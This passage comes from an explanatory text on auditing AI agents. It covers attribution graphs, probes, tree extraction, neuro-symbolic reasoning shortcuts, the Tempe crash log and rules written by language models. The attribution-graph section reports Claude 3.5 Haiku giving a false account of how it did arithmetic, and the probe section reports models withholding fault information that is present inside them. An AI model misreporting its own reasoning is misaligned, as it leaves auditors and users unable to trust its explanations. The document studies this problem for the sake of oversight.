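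2. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output.
3. They remove the weakest contributions, group similar features together, and draw the rest as a graph.
4. They change features inside the original network and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". For this prompt, they could change a fact inside the network much as an auditor can change the refund limit in ACT-R's memory.

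Another graph showed that a model had given a false explanation of its own arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1.

Attribution graphs are far from a general method for audits. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph covers only part of the calculation, because the readable network does not fully reproduce the original. The graphs also don't explain how the network selected which earlier words to use. Most of the prompts were short, while a working agent's record can run to tens of thousands of words. That rate is impressive for research into how networks work, but a customer who wants an explanation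 for a particular refusal would probably not get one.

Zheng and colleagues used a simpler kind of internal analysis in their work on failed agents. They ran small language models on the logs and recorded the numbers inside each network at the end of every step. They then trained a probe, a formula that multiplies these numbers by weights and adds the results to give each step a score. They took the step with the highest score to be the one at fault. On the shorter logs, a model with 7 billion parameters identified the right step at most 14% of the time when prompted directly, while a probe of the same model identified it 48% of the time.

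The researchers conclude that the models contain information about the fault that does not appear in their answers. The comparison slightly favors the probe, which was trained on logs with known answers. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it. To address this, Zheng and colleagues ran a second experiment that linked the parts of the network that attended to the faulty step with the parts that produced the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model then named the right step 30% of the time. This is useful evidence that a model's written output can omit information present in the network. But the largest model they probed is tiny by current standards, and outside auditors of a commercial model do not have the weights needed to probe it.

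### Replacing the network with a tree

Another approach is to train a readable program to imitate the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this with decision trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the amount is above 50, whose answers lead to an action. The obvious way to build one is to record what the network does in many situations and fit a tree to the record. But a small mistake by the tree can lead to a situation the network never reached, so the record has no example of what to do there.

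Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore lets the tree act. It looks up what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, adds these examples to the record, and fits a new tree. It repeats this many times, giving the most weight to situations where a wrong action would do the most harm. For a simple version of the video game Pong, the researchers produced a tree that played as well as the network, and they proved that it never loses. Proving this for the network is much harder.

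Verma and colleagues fitted short programs instead of trees in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their programs drove a simulated racing car more slowly than a neural network did, but they drove more smoothly and adapted better to unfamiliar tracks.

The tree's value to an auditor depends on whether it controls the agent. If the shop uses the tree to decide refunds, the path through the tree determines each decision, so a record of that path is as faithful as an ACT-R trace. The auditor can also change the amount of a claim and see where the path changes. If the network still makes the decisions, the tree only describes it. A tree that agrees with the network on 95% of claims cannot explain the other 5%, and even where they agree, the two may depend on different information. If customers in some areas tend to buy more expensive goods, for example, the tree might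 test the amount of a claim while the network uses the customer's postcode.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes this objection to explanations of opaque models in general. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong for some cases, and a user can't tell which. She proposes building a readable model from the start. For example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that gives courts risk scores based on far more information.

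The usual objection to readable models is that they perform worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London defends putting accuracy first, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked. If an opaque program diagnoses more patients correctly, insisting on a readable one could lead to avoidable deaths. This is a strong argument for testing programs by their results, but it is less useful to an auditor, because a good average result does not show whether a particular decision was justified.

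Rudin's claim about performance applies mainly to tabular data with meaningful variables, such as the amount and date of a refund request. A decision tree may handle these as well as any network, so the shop has little reason to accept an opaque policy for requests that depend only on them. Nobody has a short decision tree that can read a customer's account of how a coat came apart in the rain, so requests that depend on such an account require a learned component somewhere in the system or a person.

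### A cognitive model of a learned agent

A model that only describes a network can still show something that the network's behaviour does not. In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues fitted an ACT-R model to a neural network that played a small mission in the strategy game StarCraft II. The player had to reach either a green beacon, for a low reward, or an orange one, for a high reward. When both were present, the network always sent its unit straight towards the orange beacon, so if the green one was in the way, the unit ran into it and collected only the low reward.

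Everything the network did fits one simple rule, which is to click on orange if it is there and otherwise on green. But the rule doesn't explain why the network never went round the green beacon. The network might have detected the obstacle without having learned to avoid it, or it might not have distinguished this situation from any other with two beacons.

To find out, the researchers stored examples in ACT-R's memory. Each contained a description of the scene in an expert's terms, the action the expert would choose, and a list of 256 numbers copied from inside the network at that moment. In a new scene, the ACT-R model retrieved the example whose numbers were closest to the network's current ones and predicted that example's action. The search did not use the description, so the model could retrieve an example of a blocked path when the path was clear.

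Overall, the model predicted 70% of the network's actions, including almost all when only the green beacon was present. With two beacons and a clear path, it predicted 49%, and in about half of these scenes it retrieved "go round", the expert's action for a blocked path. With a blocked path, it predicted 36%. The numbers inside the network evidently did not separate the two situations. A statistical grouping of the same numbers confirmed this by placing blocked and clear paths in a single group. The researchers concluded that the network lacked the concept of blocking.

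The ACT-R model imitated the network poorly, but its errors help answer the fifth audit question, whether the policy was right, because they identify something the policy fails to take into account. The method can only test for concepts that an expert has thought to include. It also reveals little about any single action. The network chose every click without ACT-R, so ACT-R's trace records how the description was made rather than how the network chose each click.

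### The four kinds of evidence and the audit questions

The table scores each kind of evidence on its own, with separate rows for a tree that describes a network and a tree that controls the agent. The scores depend on the shop keeping complete logs and being able to replay runs.

| Evidence | What happened? | What produced it? | Why not the alternative? | Were the facts true? | Was the policy right and authorised? |
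|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log with replay | Yes | Partly, for inputs and steps that the auditor tests | Only how often the model chooses each action | Lists what to check | Tests can reveal bad patterns |
| Written reasoning | Partly | Suggests causes, but may omit some | Suggests reasons | May state assumptions to check | No |
| Attribution graph | No | Yes in part, for a minority of prompts | Sometimes | No | Can expose a bad method |
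| Tree or cognitive model as a description | No | No, only a hypothesis | Only a hypothesis | No | Can expose a missing concept |
| Tree in control | Yes, if the inputs are on record | Yes | Yes | No | Open to review, but without recorded reasons |

The decision tree that controls the agent scores best because its branches are explicit rules, so it no longer counts as a learned policy in this comparison. Because an algorithm wrote these rules, no author can explain why a threshold is 47 instead of 50, a weakness they share with the rules that ACT-R compiles for itself.

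When the network is in control, authorisation is the hardest question to answer. Somebody at the shop can approve a version of the model, its instructions and its test results. But nobody approved a policy of paying claims that mention a colleague, because the policy exists only in the weights and no one knew it was there. Written instructions help to some extent. If they set a limit of 50 and the model pays 60, the auditor can show that the payment broke the shop's policy without knowing why the model made it.

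## What can a rule trace show when a neural network supplies the facts?

Rules can decide a refund claim once the amount, the limit and the customer's history are in memory, but they cannot interpret a customer's letter about a damaged coat. A designer can have a neural network turn the letter into a few entries in memory and leave the choice of action to the rules. The rule trace is then as accurate as it would be without the network, but how much it explains depends on whether the entries were true, which is the fourth audit question.

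### Networks that write to the buffers

ACT-R suits this design because its rules read only the contents of the buffers, however a module produced them. David Jilk, Christian Lebiere and colleagues used this feature in SAL (Synthesis of ACT-R and Leabra), which they described in 2008. Leabra is a neural-network architecture modelled on the brain. In an early demonstration, a Leabra network identified objects in images from a simulated environment, and ACT-R's rules used the results to steer an agent towards a target. Vinokurov and colleagues combined the two programs again in 2011 to classify images, and Somers and colleagues cite that work as similar to their own. ACT-R's trace is faithful in SAL because its rules choose the action, whereas in the StarCraft study by Somers and colleagues ACT-R only described a network.

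A trace can be faithful even when the decision it records depends on a false entry. Suppose the shop adds a network that compares each new customer with old records, to identify people who order under another spelling or address. A customer who received a refund in March under a maiden name now claims 40. The network fails to link the customer to the old record and writes "no earlier claim" into the goal buffer. REFER REPEAT CLAIM therefore cannot match, and the shop pays. An auditor could check every line of a complete trace and find no fault, although the shop should have considered a referral.

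The shop can make such errors easier to find by storing, with each entry, the records that the network compared, the network's version and its score. If the score was 0.48 and the threshold for a match was 0.5, the auditor has a reason to check the records again. The network's test results are less helpful for judging a single claim. If a fifth of claimants have an earlier claim, and the network misses 5% of these claimants and makes no other mistakes, then about 1.2% of its "no earlier claim" entries are false, but the trace does not show which ones.

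### Language models as translators

A language model can fill a rule-based agent's memory from ordinary speech. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes a kitchen robot in which a language model translates a person's instructions into symbols for a Soar agent. Soar then compares the translation with its stored knowledge of the kitchen and can ask the person to confirm before it acts. For example, if the language model suggests a drawer for the bread knife, Soar can look up where it found the knife before.

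Lindes and Skiker have not yet built the whole robot, but they tested the translation step by hand with ChatGPT in August 2025. They gave it a description of a simulated kitchen in eight formats and asked it each time which objects ten phrases referred to. It chose the right object in 55 of 80 cases. For "the second cabinet to the left of the microwave", it was right in only two of eight cases and chose the second cabinet to the right in five.

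Soar's check would probably not catch that mistake. Both cabinets exist and the robot can open either, so the wrong translation doesn't conflict with anything in Soar's memory. A consistency check detects a false entry only if the agent already holds a fact that contradicts it. Asking the person is more reliable, but the robot isn't much help if it asks about every cabinet.

Translation can also lose information. Lindes and Skiker had ChatGPT rewrite a recipe for scrambled eggs using a short list of commands a robot could follow. "Add a pinch of salt" became "Pick up salt" and "Put down salt in bowl". A robot that followed these commands literally might leave the salt cellar in the eggs, and the trace of its rules would show that it followed its instructions. An auditor would need the original recipe to see that the translation had left out "a pinch".

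They also suggest that the language model should only turn a phrase into logical operations, such as "cabinet", "left of the microwave" and "second", and that Soar should work out which object fits. This would leave a better record, because an auditor could compare the operations with the person's words and follow the rest of the search in Soar's trace, instead of having only the language model's answer about which cabinet was meant.

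### Symbols that satisfy the rules but mean something else

The mistakes so far are occasional errors by a network that usually gets the facts right. A network can also learn the wrong meaning for a symbol and use it consistently. This can happen when developers train the network and the rules together on the correct final actions, without labels showing which facts are true in each example. Developers often leave out these labels because labelling every fact is expensive.

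Suppose a car follows the rule "IF pedestrian or red light THEN stop". Developers train its neural network on street pictures labeled with the correct action, and the network has to learn when to write "pedestrian" and "red light" into memory. A network that swaps the two, writing "red light" for every pedestrian and "pedestrian" for every red light, still makes the car stop whenever it should. Because the final action is always correct, training doesn't correct the swap. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut.

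Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe two consequences in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. First, the car's explanations are misleading, since it will report a red light when it has stopped for a pedestrian. Second, problems can appear when someone reuses the network under new rules. If the new rules let an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency, the swapped symbols may cause it to drive on when there are people in the road.

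A trace with swapped symbols also passes the test for faithfulness. If an auditor deletes the entry "red light" from memory and reruns the cycle, the car no longer stops, so the entry caused the stop. The trace is wrong only about what the entry stands for, and experiments on the rules alone can't reveal that error.

The definition can be put exactly. Let g be the true facts of a situation, α(g) the facts that the network writes, and β the function by which the rules turn facts into an action. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if

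β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data, although α(g) ≠ g for at least one situation.

The stopping rule allows 26 shortcuts. There are four situations: neither a pedestrian nor a red light, only a pedestrian, only a red light, and both. The network must report the first correctly, or the car would stop for no reason. It can report each of the other three as any of those three, because they all lead to "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign symbols to situations, only one of which is correct. More pictures of the same four situations would not remove any of the shortcuts. If each situation required a different action, there would be no shortcuts.

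Developers can therefore check for reasoning shortcuts before training. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, provide a program that counts the shortcuts a task allows. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, provide a program that checks whether the rules allow only the intended meaning and adds constraints until they do. They also prove that this check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of rules.

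The analysis depends on describing the task correctly. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that one of Takemura and colleagues' definitions assumes that all symbols take values from the same set, whereas in realistic tests an object may have two possible colours and three sizes. In one test, padding the smaller sets to a common size made 91% of solution pairs look like unexplained failures, compared with 0% under a definition that allows different sets.

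Xu also trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits and found 94 shortcuts, all in multiplications with the answer 0. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so the correct answer gives the network no information about that other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that multiplying by 7, instead of by 0, always gave the same answer, all the shortcuts were in multiplications involving 7. The stopping rule has the same weakness, because once there is a pedestrian in the road, the colour of the light doesn't affect the decision. An auditor can read the rules to find cases where one fact settles the result, and test the network's entries in those cases first.

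### How often networks learn shortcuts

Networks do not always learn a shortcut when a task allows one, so researchers have measured how often they do. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) tested three methods of training a network together with rules: DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. For each method they collected 30 networks that gave almost perfect final answers. Every network had learned a shortcut in a task that asked whether three binary digits contained an odd number of 1s, and 83 to 100% had learned one in a task that asked for the sum of two handwritten digits. In both tasks, the training data contained every possible combination of digits.

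The shortcuts disappeared when the researchers made the networks process each digit separately. That is easy with two digits side by side but hard with a street scene, where something first has to find the pedestrian. This method also failed when the training data left out most combinations. With only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 85 for the sums and 0.1 for the digits themselves. F1 scores run from 0 to 100 and account for both false detections and missed cases.

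The same researchers trained DeepProbLog on real dashboard-camera images, with 21 facts about each scene and rules for when to go forward, stop or turn. It scored 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the facts. Part of that gap may come from ordinary recognition errors, since a network can miss a distant traffic light without having learned a wrong meaning for it. But they also found that for some actions the network reported the same set of facts in every scene, so an auditor would read the same reason for each of those decisions, whatever was on the road.

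Bortolotti and colleagues used simulated streets so that they could also change the rules afterwards. DeepProbLog, which uses explicit rules, scored 80 for the actions and 49 for the facts. When they applied new rules that let the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency, its score for actions fell to 62. An ordinary neural network's score fell further, from 93 to 47, but the score of a network built on CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned images, fell only from 90 to 81. Explicit rules therefore made the drop smaller than it was for the ordinary network, but broad training on images reduced it more.

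### Remedies and how well they work

The most direct remedy is to label the facts in the training pictures. Marconato and colleagues tried this on the dashboard pictures, and also tried a penalty that discourages the network from reporting the same few facts all the time:

| Training of DeepProbLog | Score for actions | Score for facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With the penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
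| With labelled facts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Training with labels for the facts raised the score for facts by about 21 points but lowered the score for actions by about 3. A developer who cares only about the actions would therefore choose the version trained without labels, whose traces are less accurate. In many pictures where a left turn was correct, annotators had wrongly marked as absent the facts that would justify the turn, and the network learned to do the same. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of facts, or about two million combinations for 21 yes-or-no facts.

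Training a network on several tasks at once can work very well. If it has to get both the sum and the product of two digits right, a sum of 5 and a product of 6 leave only the digits 2 and 3. In the 2023 experiments, networks trained on sums alone scored 0 for the digits, those trained on products alone scored 38 to 78, and those trained on both scored 98 or more. For the car, the ambulance rules could serve as the second task, because they treat pedestrians and red lights differently. But somebody has to collect examples of ambulances in emergencies, and it isn't always obvious which extra task would separate two symbols.

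A third approach leaves the shortcuts in place and tries to show which entries they affect. A method called BEARS trains five to ten networks and rewards them for finding different shortcuts. If one network outputs "pedestrian" where another outputs "red light", but all of them agree about green lights, an auditor has reason to distrust the first two symbols. Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview that an auditor usually can't detect this problem from a single network, because it assigns high confidence to wrong symbols too. Developers can also use the disagreement to decide which facts to pay people to label.

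The record of this uncertainty must show which facts occur together. Suppose half the networks report only a pedestrian and half only a red light, so all of them make the car stop. If the log stores only the average for each symbol, .5, and the rules treat the symbols as independent, the calculated chance that the road is clear is .5 × .5 = .25. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this error by having one network learn which facts go together. Agreement among networks doesn't prove that the facts are correct, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

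According to the overview, none of the remedies researchers have tried on the dashboard pictures prevents every shortcut. Large pretrained models may need these remedies less because they have already learned to distinguish people from traffic lights, but the overview cites evidence that they still miss some basic visual concepts. Further training can also make a network's symbols lose their correct meanings. In an experiment in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, a network learned good symbols for one task and quickly lost them while learning a second. Traces from before and after the second task would show the same rules and symbol names, so an auditor needs to know which version of the network was running and how well it recognised each fact.

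### Numbers that carry more than their name

A symbol can have the right meaning and still carry extra information. This problem, called concept leakage, can occur when the rules use the network's numbers instead of a plain yes or no, as DeepProbLog's rules do. If the network gives a probability of .9 for a red light and .2 for a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent, the rules give a probability of 1 − (.1 × .8) = .92 for stopping.

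Suppose the shop's network scores the damage to a returned coat from 0 to 1, and a rule approves the refund if the score is above .75. The shop trained the network on past decisions by staff, who were less generous to customers from one district. The network can reproduce this bias by scoring the same torn coat .79 from most addresses and .71 from that district. Both scores suggest serious damage. The trace correctly records that the refund was refused because the damage score was too low, but it doesn't show that the customer's address affected the score, because the address appears in no rule.

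Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They used a network with two symbols, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and gave it other digits. Both symbols are false for all of these digits, so they should not help tell odd from even. But a second program did this better than chance by using the exact numbers the network produced for the two symbols.

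Rounding each score to yes or no before the rules use it removes most of the extra information the score could carry. Rounding would not help the customer with the torn coat if the shop rounds at .75, because the two scores would become "damaged" and "not damaged". But anyone who looked at the coat could see that the second entry was false. The auditor can also test for leakage by changing the address on the claim but not the photographs, and checking whether the damage score changes.

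### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a human operator at the wheel. Its software was not a production system, but it divided the work in a similar way. A perception program classified objects and tracked them, and explicit rules used the results to predict where each object would go and whether to brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

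| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

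The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, a rule discarded the record of where she had been, so the software treated her as a new, stationary object. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a new record, it assumed that she would continue along her lane. It therefore never predicted that she would walk across the road.

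The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another rule held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety practices.

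The investigators could tell from the log when each rule took effect, what information it used and what it prevented. They could also judge that the rules were poorly designed, because the software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber later removed the delay and changed how the software tracks objects. It told the NTSB that the revised software, given the same sensor data, would have identified a pedestrian and started to brake about four seconds before the impact. This is strong evidence that changes to the software could have prevented the death, although the test did not measure the effect of each change.

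The timeline contains much less information about the classifier. It records the labels "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds and "bicycle" at 2.6, but not what in the sensor data led to either label or why the label kept changing. To find out, an investigator would need the classifier itself, the sensor data, and methods for examining the inside of a network.

An auditor could have seen from the log alone that something was wrong, because the labels changed and one object can't be a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle the next. But if the software had written "vehicle" throughout, the log would have been consistent and just as false. The refund agent's "no earlier claim" is an error of this kind. In both cases, an auditor can use the trace to find the entry on which the decision depended, and so the component at fault if the entry is false, but can't tell from the trace whether it is false. The investigators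 knew that the "bicycle" was a woman on foot because there was a video of the road and because she had died there.

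## What can a rule trace show when a language model writes or replaces the rules?

Investigators of the Tempe crash could learn why the car's software delayed braking, because engineers at Uber had written that rule and could explain why. A language model can also write rules, which removes much of the labour that production systems used to require. Some designs store the model's rules and let them control the agent. Others use rules only to train a network, or build the rules out of networks. The word "rules" covers all of these designs, so an auditor first has to find out what selects the action when the agent runs.

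### Rules written in advance

Zhu and Simmons (2024), in *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, asked a language model how an agent should act in particular situations during kitchen tasks, and stored the answers as production rules. *NL2CA* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three faults that Zhu and Simmons reported. Some rules contain function calls that the program can't run, some have conditions that are too narrow or too broad, and some duplicate rules the agent already has. A program can find the faulty calls by running the rules and the duplicates by comparing them. A condition that is too broad is harder to catch because someone has to know what the agent should do.

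Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, chose a task where success is easy to judge. In the water-jug puzzle, one has to measure an exact amount, such as 1 litre, with unmarked jugs of 3 and 5 litres. Their program produces Soar rules for a puzzle in repeated rounds:

1. A language model reads the puzzle and writes rules, with help from Soar's documentation and a library of examples.
2. Soar runs the rules.
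3. A language model acting as critic reads the trace and the number of decision cycles, and suggests changes.
4. The first model writes a new version, and the program keeps the best versions as examples for later rounds.

In a test on 100 puzzles, language models asked for rules without an example produced no working set for any puzzle. With one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 55 puzzles and Qwen Max on 66. The full process raised Qwen's score to 91, and a smaller Gemini model reached 86. A basic set of handwritten rules solved 84, but needed about 27,000 cycles on average, compared with 16 for Qwen's rules. The shortest possible solutions average 8.

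Running the rules is a strong check here, because anyone can tell whether a jug holds exactly 1 litre. It would be a much weaker check for refunds. If the shop runs a new rule that approves claims from people who have been customers for at least five years, it learns that the rule runs and pays those claims, but not whether it should pay them.

Even in the puzzles, a rule can pass the check and still be a poor choice. For measuring 2 litres with jugs of 4 and 9 litres, the process produced rules that prefer filling the smaller jug and discourage emptying the larger one. These rules averaged 13 cycles, while the shortest solution takes 11, counting the starting state as a cycle. Working through the puzzle by hand suggests that the preference for the smaller jug is the reason, since starting with that jug takes 12 moves and starting with the larger one takes 10. A trace would show this preference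 clearly and correctly every time, even though it leads the agent away from the shortest solution. An auditor could at least learn what the rule was meant to improve from the critic's suggestions and the score of each version.

### Rules from interviews with drivers

A language model can also write rules from what people say about their own decisions. Deng and colleagues put 34 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator and recorded about 70 trials in each of three situations. In the first, another car cuts in on a highway. In the second, a pedestrian crosses during a right turn, and in the third, another car changes lanes while the driver is overtaking. The researchers then interviewed the drivers about their decisions and turned the interviews into rules:

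1. A language model translates each passage into a logical formula. Other language models criticise the translation until they all accept it or the process reaches a set limit.
2. The program keeps only formulas of the form "whenever *a* is true, *b* is true", which can become if-then rules.
3. A language model writes each rule as code for pyactr, a version of ACT-R in the programming language Python. If the code fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.
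4. The program discards rules that have the same meaning as existing ones.
5. The agent learns a utility for each rule by comparing its own choices with the recorded driving.

The second step can lose information. A driver might say, "I keep braking until she has crossed." A single if-then rule can't express the "until" in the resulting formula, so the program rejects the formula. That is safer than storing a distorted version, but an auditor who reads only the finished rules won't know anything is missing.

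The last step is supposed to deal with rules that are too broad or too narrow. A rule receives a reward of 10 when the agent's action matches the driver's and 0 when it doesn't, less a small deduction for delay. After enough practice, a rule that always leads to a match has a utility near 10, and one that never does has a utility near 0. With the study's noise setting, the low-utility rule would be chosen over the high-utility one about once in every 1,200 times that both apply. But if no other rule applies, the low-utility rule fires every time. This is most likely in unusual situations, where the recorded driving also offers the fewest examples to learn from.

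Deng and colleagues compared two versions of the process. One used only what the drivers had said, and in the other a language model also filled in details of the situation that the drivers had left out. The table gives the percentage of successful drives, with results for the human drivers and for an agent with rules written by experts:

| Situation | Human drivers | Experts' rules | Interviews as stated | Interviews with gaps filled |
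|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 54 | 25 | 59 | 12 |
| Right turn | 84 | 75 | 86 | 77 |
| Lane change | 86 | 96 | 91 | 64 |

Each agent made 50 test drives per situation, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 59% to 12% on the highway is too large to dismiss. Deng and colleagues suggest that the added details made the conditions too restrictive, leaving the agent with fewer options.

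The version that kept to the interviews also leaves better evidence for an audit. An auditor can compare each rule with the interview passage it came from to check that the driver said it. No driver is responsible for a condition that the language model added. Rules with a source still need this check, because the translation into a formula can go wrong. On a set of difficult test sentences, 81% of the formulas were correct.

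### Rules written when the agent is stuck

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CogRec*, describe an agent that recommends films and other products, and keeps adding rules as it works. It runs on Soar and starts with about 500 rules written by the language model DeepSeek-V3. When these rules can't settle a choice, the agent asks the language model and turns the answer into a new rule. The paper follows one recommendation through this process:

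1. A user likes science fiction and mysteries. Several science-fiction films are suitable, and Soar reaches an impasse because its rules don't favour any of them.
2. The program writes a prompt from the contents of working memory, including the user's tastes, the films already watched, the candidates and the reason for the impasse. The prompt asks for a choice with numbered reasons.
3. The language model recommends *Blade Runner 2049*. It gives two reasons: the user's history suggests a taste for cyberpunk, and this is a cyberpunk film.
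4. A parser turns the two reasons into conditions and the recommendation into an action.
5. The program replaces "cyberpunk" with a variable and stores a permanent rule. If the user likes a genre and a candidate belongs to that genre, the rule proposes the candidate.

The stored rule is much broader than the answer it came from. The language model selected one film based on the user's narrower taste within science fiction, but the rule applies to any genre the user likes. In the simplified form printed in the paper, the rule would propose every science-fiction film to this user, so it could bring back the tie it was supposed to resolve.

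For later recommendations, the trace is faithful, because Soar carries out the rule once it is in memory, and deleting the rule can change what the agent proposes. This holds even if the language model's stated reasons were not the ones that led to its original answer, since the parser has turned them into the test that each new film has to pass.

The first recommendation is different because the language model chose the film before the rule existed. The model may have chosen *Blade Runner 2049* because the film is famous, and added the remarks about cyberpunk because the prompt asked for reasons. If the trace lists the new rule as the cause of that choice, the explanation is untested. An auditor could test the explanation by removing the cyberpunk films from the user's history and sending the prompt again several times.

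In both cases, the trace gives no reason to believe the rule. Suppose the refund agent can't decide whether to approve or refer a claim, so it queries a language model. The response is to approve the claim for two reasons: the customer has bought from the shop for five years, and long-standing customers seldom make false claims. The program then stores a rule that approves claims from customers of five years or more. The first reason has become the rule's condition. The second is the only support for the rule, but the rule doesn't include it, and nobody has checked whether it is true. MYCIN's rules also lacked their justifications, but Clancey could at least ask the doctors who had supplied the rules.

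Soar's own chunking has a better basis for a rule's conditions, because it works backwards through the rules that fired to produce a result. In CogRec, the language model makes the choice without firing any rules, so CogRec takes the conditions from the text of the model's answer. Blocking a doubtful rule and repeating the original reasoning is also a weaker test in CogRec, because a language model may answer differently the second time. Ten repetitions would show how stable the answer is, but a stable answer can still be wrong.

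A language model that judges each claim separately may make a mistake on one claim and avoid it on the next, but a mistake stored as a rule recurs on every claim that matches. In return, the shop gets a short rule that someone can read, test on old claims and delete.

Hu and colleagues have good evidence that the rules are useful. On a standard set of film ratings, CogRec's ten recommendations included the user's next film 31.2% of the time, compared with 29.0% for DeepSeek-V3 on its own and 5.1% for Soar with about 20 handwritten rules. When the researchers stopped CogRec from storing new rules, its accuracy fell almost to that of the language model alone. CogRec also queried the language model less often as it gained experience.

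The CogRec paper presents explainability as one of the system's main advantages but does not measure it. It claims that the trace is far more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, and supports this with the *Blade Runner 2049* example. A direct test would be to delete the rule named in each explanation and count how often the recommendation changes. Another would be to show people the explanations and see whether they could spot the bad rules.

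### What a record of a rule's origin should contain

An auditor can judge a rule like the one about long-standing customers only with good rule provenance. For a rule that a language model wrote, the record should contain:

- the exact wording of the rule, with the dates when it came into force and when anyone changed it
- the version and settings of the language model, the full prompt and the full reply
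- the contents of memory when the agent got stuck, or the interview passage behind the rule
- the version of the program that turned the reply into a rule, and anything it generalised or rejected
- the reason to believe the rule, kept separate from its conditions, and the evidence for that reason
- the cases on which someone tested the rule, including those where it failed
- the person who approved the rule, and what that person had seen

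Software can save the first four items automatically. They show where the rule came from, but even a complete copy of the prompt and reply isn't evidence that the statement about long-standing customers is true. The last three items take human work. To check that statement, someone would have to look up how many false claims the shop has had from long-standing and new customers.

The time needed for human review is a serious obstacle. At five minutes a rule, a person would need about 42 hours to review CogRec's first 500 rules, and the agent then keeps adding more. Each addition also changes the agent, so an earlier approval may not cover the rules now in force. A shop could reduce this risk by using the language model's answer for the current claim but keeping the new rule out of permanent memory until someone approves it. The agent would ask for help more often in the meantime, losing part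 of what CogRec gains by learning. That trade-off seems reasonable for refunds, though perhaps not for film recommendations.

### Rules used as training data

Rules can also disappear from the agent altogether. In *LLM-ACTR*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues trained a language model to imitate an ACT-R program that decides which of two factory stages, pre-assembly or assembly, to speed up. The goal is to shorten production time with as little increase in defects as possible. The program has 18 rules, which represent novice, intermediate and expert strategies. It learns from rewards and gradually moves from the novice strategy to the expert one.

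This program leaves a very informative trace. In one run it fires a rule called DECIDE-BRUTE, which belongs to the novice strategy, and chooses assembly with the remark that assembly is always a good place to save time. The program then evaluates the cost and gives itself a reward of −2. After a deduction of .2 for delay, the utility of DECIDE-BRUTE changes from 3 to

3 + .2 × (−2.2 − 3) = 1.96

The trace prints this calculation, so an auditor can see why the novice strategy becomes less likely on the next trial.

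The researchers then used the program's output to train Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They turned 240 traces into lists of numbers, averaged them, and added the result to the signals in an early layer. They also took 2,012 of the ACT-R program's decisions and used four-fifths to train the network and the rest to test it. The system reads a question about the factory and outputs 0 for pre-assembly or 1 for assembly.

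No rule fires when this system decides. If someone deleted DECIDE-BRUTE from the ACT-R program after training, the language model would still give the same answers. The ACT-R traces are part of the record of how the language model was trained, like the old refund decisions a shop might use to train a network. They don't trace the language model's own decisions, so an auditor who cited one to explain an answer would be describing the ACT-R program instead.

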